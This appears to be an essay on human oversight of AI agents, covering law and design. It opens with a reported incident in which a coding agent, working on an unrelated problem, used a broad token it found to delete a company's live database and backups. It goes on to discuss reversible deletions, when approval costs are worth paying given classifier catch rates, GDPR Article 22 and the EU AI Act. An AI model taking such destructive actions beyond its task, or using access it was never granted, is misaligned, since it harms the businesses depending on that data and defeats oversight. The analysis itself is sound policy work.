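The coding agent Cursor, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single command also removed the backups, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that some of the company's customers "literally cannot operate their businesses without us".

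Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the database. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of events. The agent was working on an unrelated problem and decided that deleting something would help. It found a token, a kind of password for programs, stored on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the account, the widest level Railway offers, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway had not made the choice between levels clear.

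A person who deleted the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but deletions sent by programs had no such delay. Railway had assumed that a program sending a valid command was carrying out a decision somebody had already made. That was reasonable for the simple scripts that used to send most of these commands, but an agent makes some of those decisions itself.

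Early reports, including the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), described significant data loss. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that Railway recovered the data within days, apparently all of it. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to commands from programs and also delayed the deletion of backups. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

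Railway could have required a person to confirm every deletion but chose to make deletions reversible. This is still human oversight, since someone can now notice the mistake and undo it. It also suits human abilities better. A car rental company needs no training to notice that its bookings have vanished, whereas a user asked to approve the command would have seen a line of code containing a long identification number. Anthropic's testers mostly approved even clearly dangerous commands.

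As with Patriot, the safeguard came after the loss, although Railway already had it on its website. Railway probably had mixed motives. Crane's post had spread widely among programmers, who are Railway's customers, so a quick fix protected the company's reputation as well as their data. A delay makes it possible to restore a deleted database, but not to recall a payment or a leaked secret.

### When approval is worth its cost

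Anthropic's experiment allows a rough estimate of when it pays to approve an agent's actions one by one. If a programmer costs $90 an hour and takes 10 seconds to consider a request, each review costs 25 cents. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous and would cause $10,000 of damage, the expected loss is $1 per command. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of the dangerous commands therefore saves less than 14 cents per command, which is less than the review costs. Once the classifier is running, the reviewer catches only six more of every 1,053 dangerous commands, which saves about half a cent per command.

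If the dangerous command would instead cause $1 million of damage, the expected loss is $100 per command. Adding human approval to the classifier then saves about 57 cents per command, which is more than it costs. Only the catch rates come from experiments, and the other figures are hypothetical, but the comparison supports Anthropic's advice to keep human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

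In this example, the programmer's company bears the whole loss and has nobody else to blame, yet it still does better to drop approval for ordinary work. Speed and boredom are therefore enough to explain why so many users have switched the requests off, without liability as a further reason.

Liability matters more when the damage falls on others. A bank that lets an agent reject loan applications saves the cost of a reviewer on every application, while the people it wrongly rejects bear most of the harm. The bank could therefore save money by removing the reviewer even if the reviewer prevented far more harm than their pay cost the bank. Developers' policies and the law require human review in such cases, where the people affected also have the strongest claim to it on principle.

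### The law's older demand for a human decision

That claim is much older than AI agents. France's data protection act of 1978 barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile, and barred officials and companies from basing such an assessment on a profile alone. The act followed a public outcry over a government plan to link citizens' files through a single identification number. Lawmakers feared what the state could do with such files and thought that computers should serve citizens. Computers made few decisions about people at the time, so lawmakers had no long record of errors or lawsuits to react to. The act is therefore some of the best evidence for the principle explanation.

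The European Union adopted a version of the French rule in its 1995 data protection directive, which Article 22 of the GDPR replaced in 2018. While drafting the directive in 1992, the European Commission described automation bias when it warned that a human might give a computer's apparently objective result too much weight and so abdicate responsibility. Even so, the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company can avoid it by adding a human.

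Article 22 also has large exceptions. A company may automate a decision if automation is necessary for a contract, a law allows it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. The law guarantees them a human to answer an objection, but not one to make the original decision. This matches the weaker version of the argument from dignity, in which the human matters because of what they do.

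SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued before the EU's Court of Justice that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. In 2023 the court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling partly closes the loophole that Binns and Veale had identified, in which companies avoid Article 22 by having software do the sorting and a human formally decide at the end.

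Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or credit, so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject an output and stop the system. The stated purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the unreliability explanation fits Article 14 better than it fits Article 22. Article 14 resembles the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in this respect, but unlike the directive, it specifies for developers what the overseer must be able to do.

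None of this binds companies yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Lawmakers have kept the principle, but the postponement shows they are willing to delay it because of practical burdens.

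OpenAI already requires human review in many of the same fields. Its list of sensitive areas closely resembles the Act's list of high-risk uses, and both include migration and the safety components of products, so OpenAI probably drew on the Act. It may have done so only to limit its own legal exposure, but a rule that European lawmakers justified partly by people's rights would still apply to OpenAI's customers in countries with no such law.

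### Setting limits before the agent starts

Neither Article 22 nor Article 14 fits agents well, because both assume an identifiable decision for a human to make or overturn. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an academic whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approves each reply, she might as well write them herself. If she only looks at a monthly summary, she may discover too late that the agent has been revealing a colleague's unpublished work.

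They propose that she exercise most of her control beforehand. She would write down what the agent may do, which values it should respect, and when it must stop and ask. Afterwards she would inspect its records and revise the rules. They argue that this still counts as human oversight, and may satisfy Article 14, because her decisions shape what the agent does even though she doesn't watch it.

Some of this already exists. Companies that use auto mode can add their own list of actions the agent must never take, and the agent returns to the user after repeated blocks. Railway's narrower tokens serve the same purpose, and one could have kept the PocketOS agent away from the database, depending on how the company had divided its systems.

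More controversially, Baum and colleagues hold that the person who set the rules is morally responsible for what the agent does, even without being at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. This would close the responsibility gap that worried Sparrow, because someone would always be responsible. The proposal suits an organisation with lawyers, engineers and time to write careful rules.

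This argument suits a small business less well. Its owner may accept the default settings without understanding them, or store a token without knowing how much it can delete. Holding the owner answerable for the agent's actions could create another moral crumple zone, where the person's supposed control lies in the settings page instead of the approval button. The argument depends on the owner having a real chance to take precautions, which depends largely on how clearly the developer and the cloud provider explain the choices.
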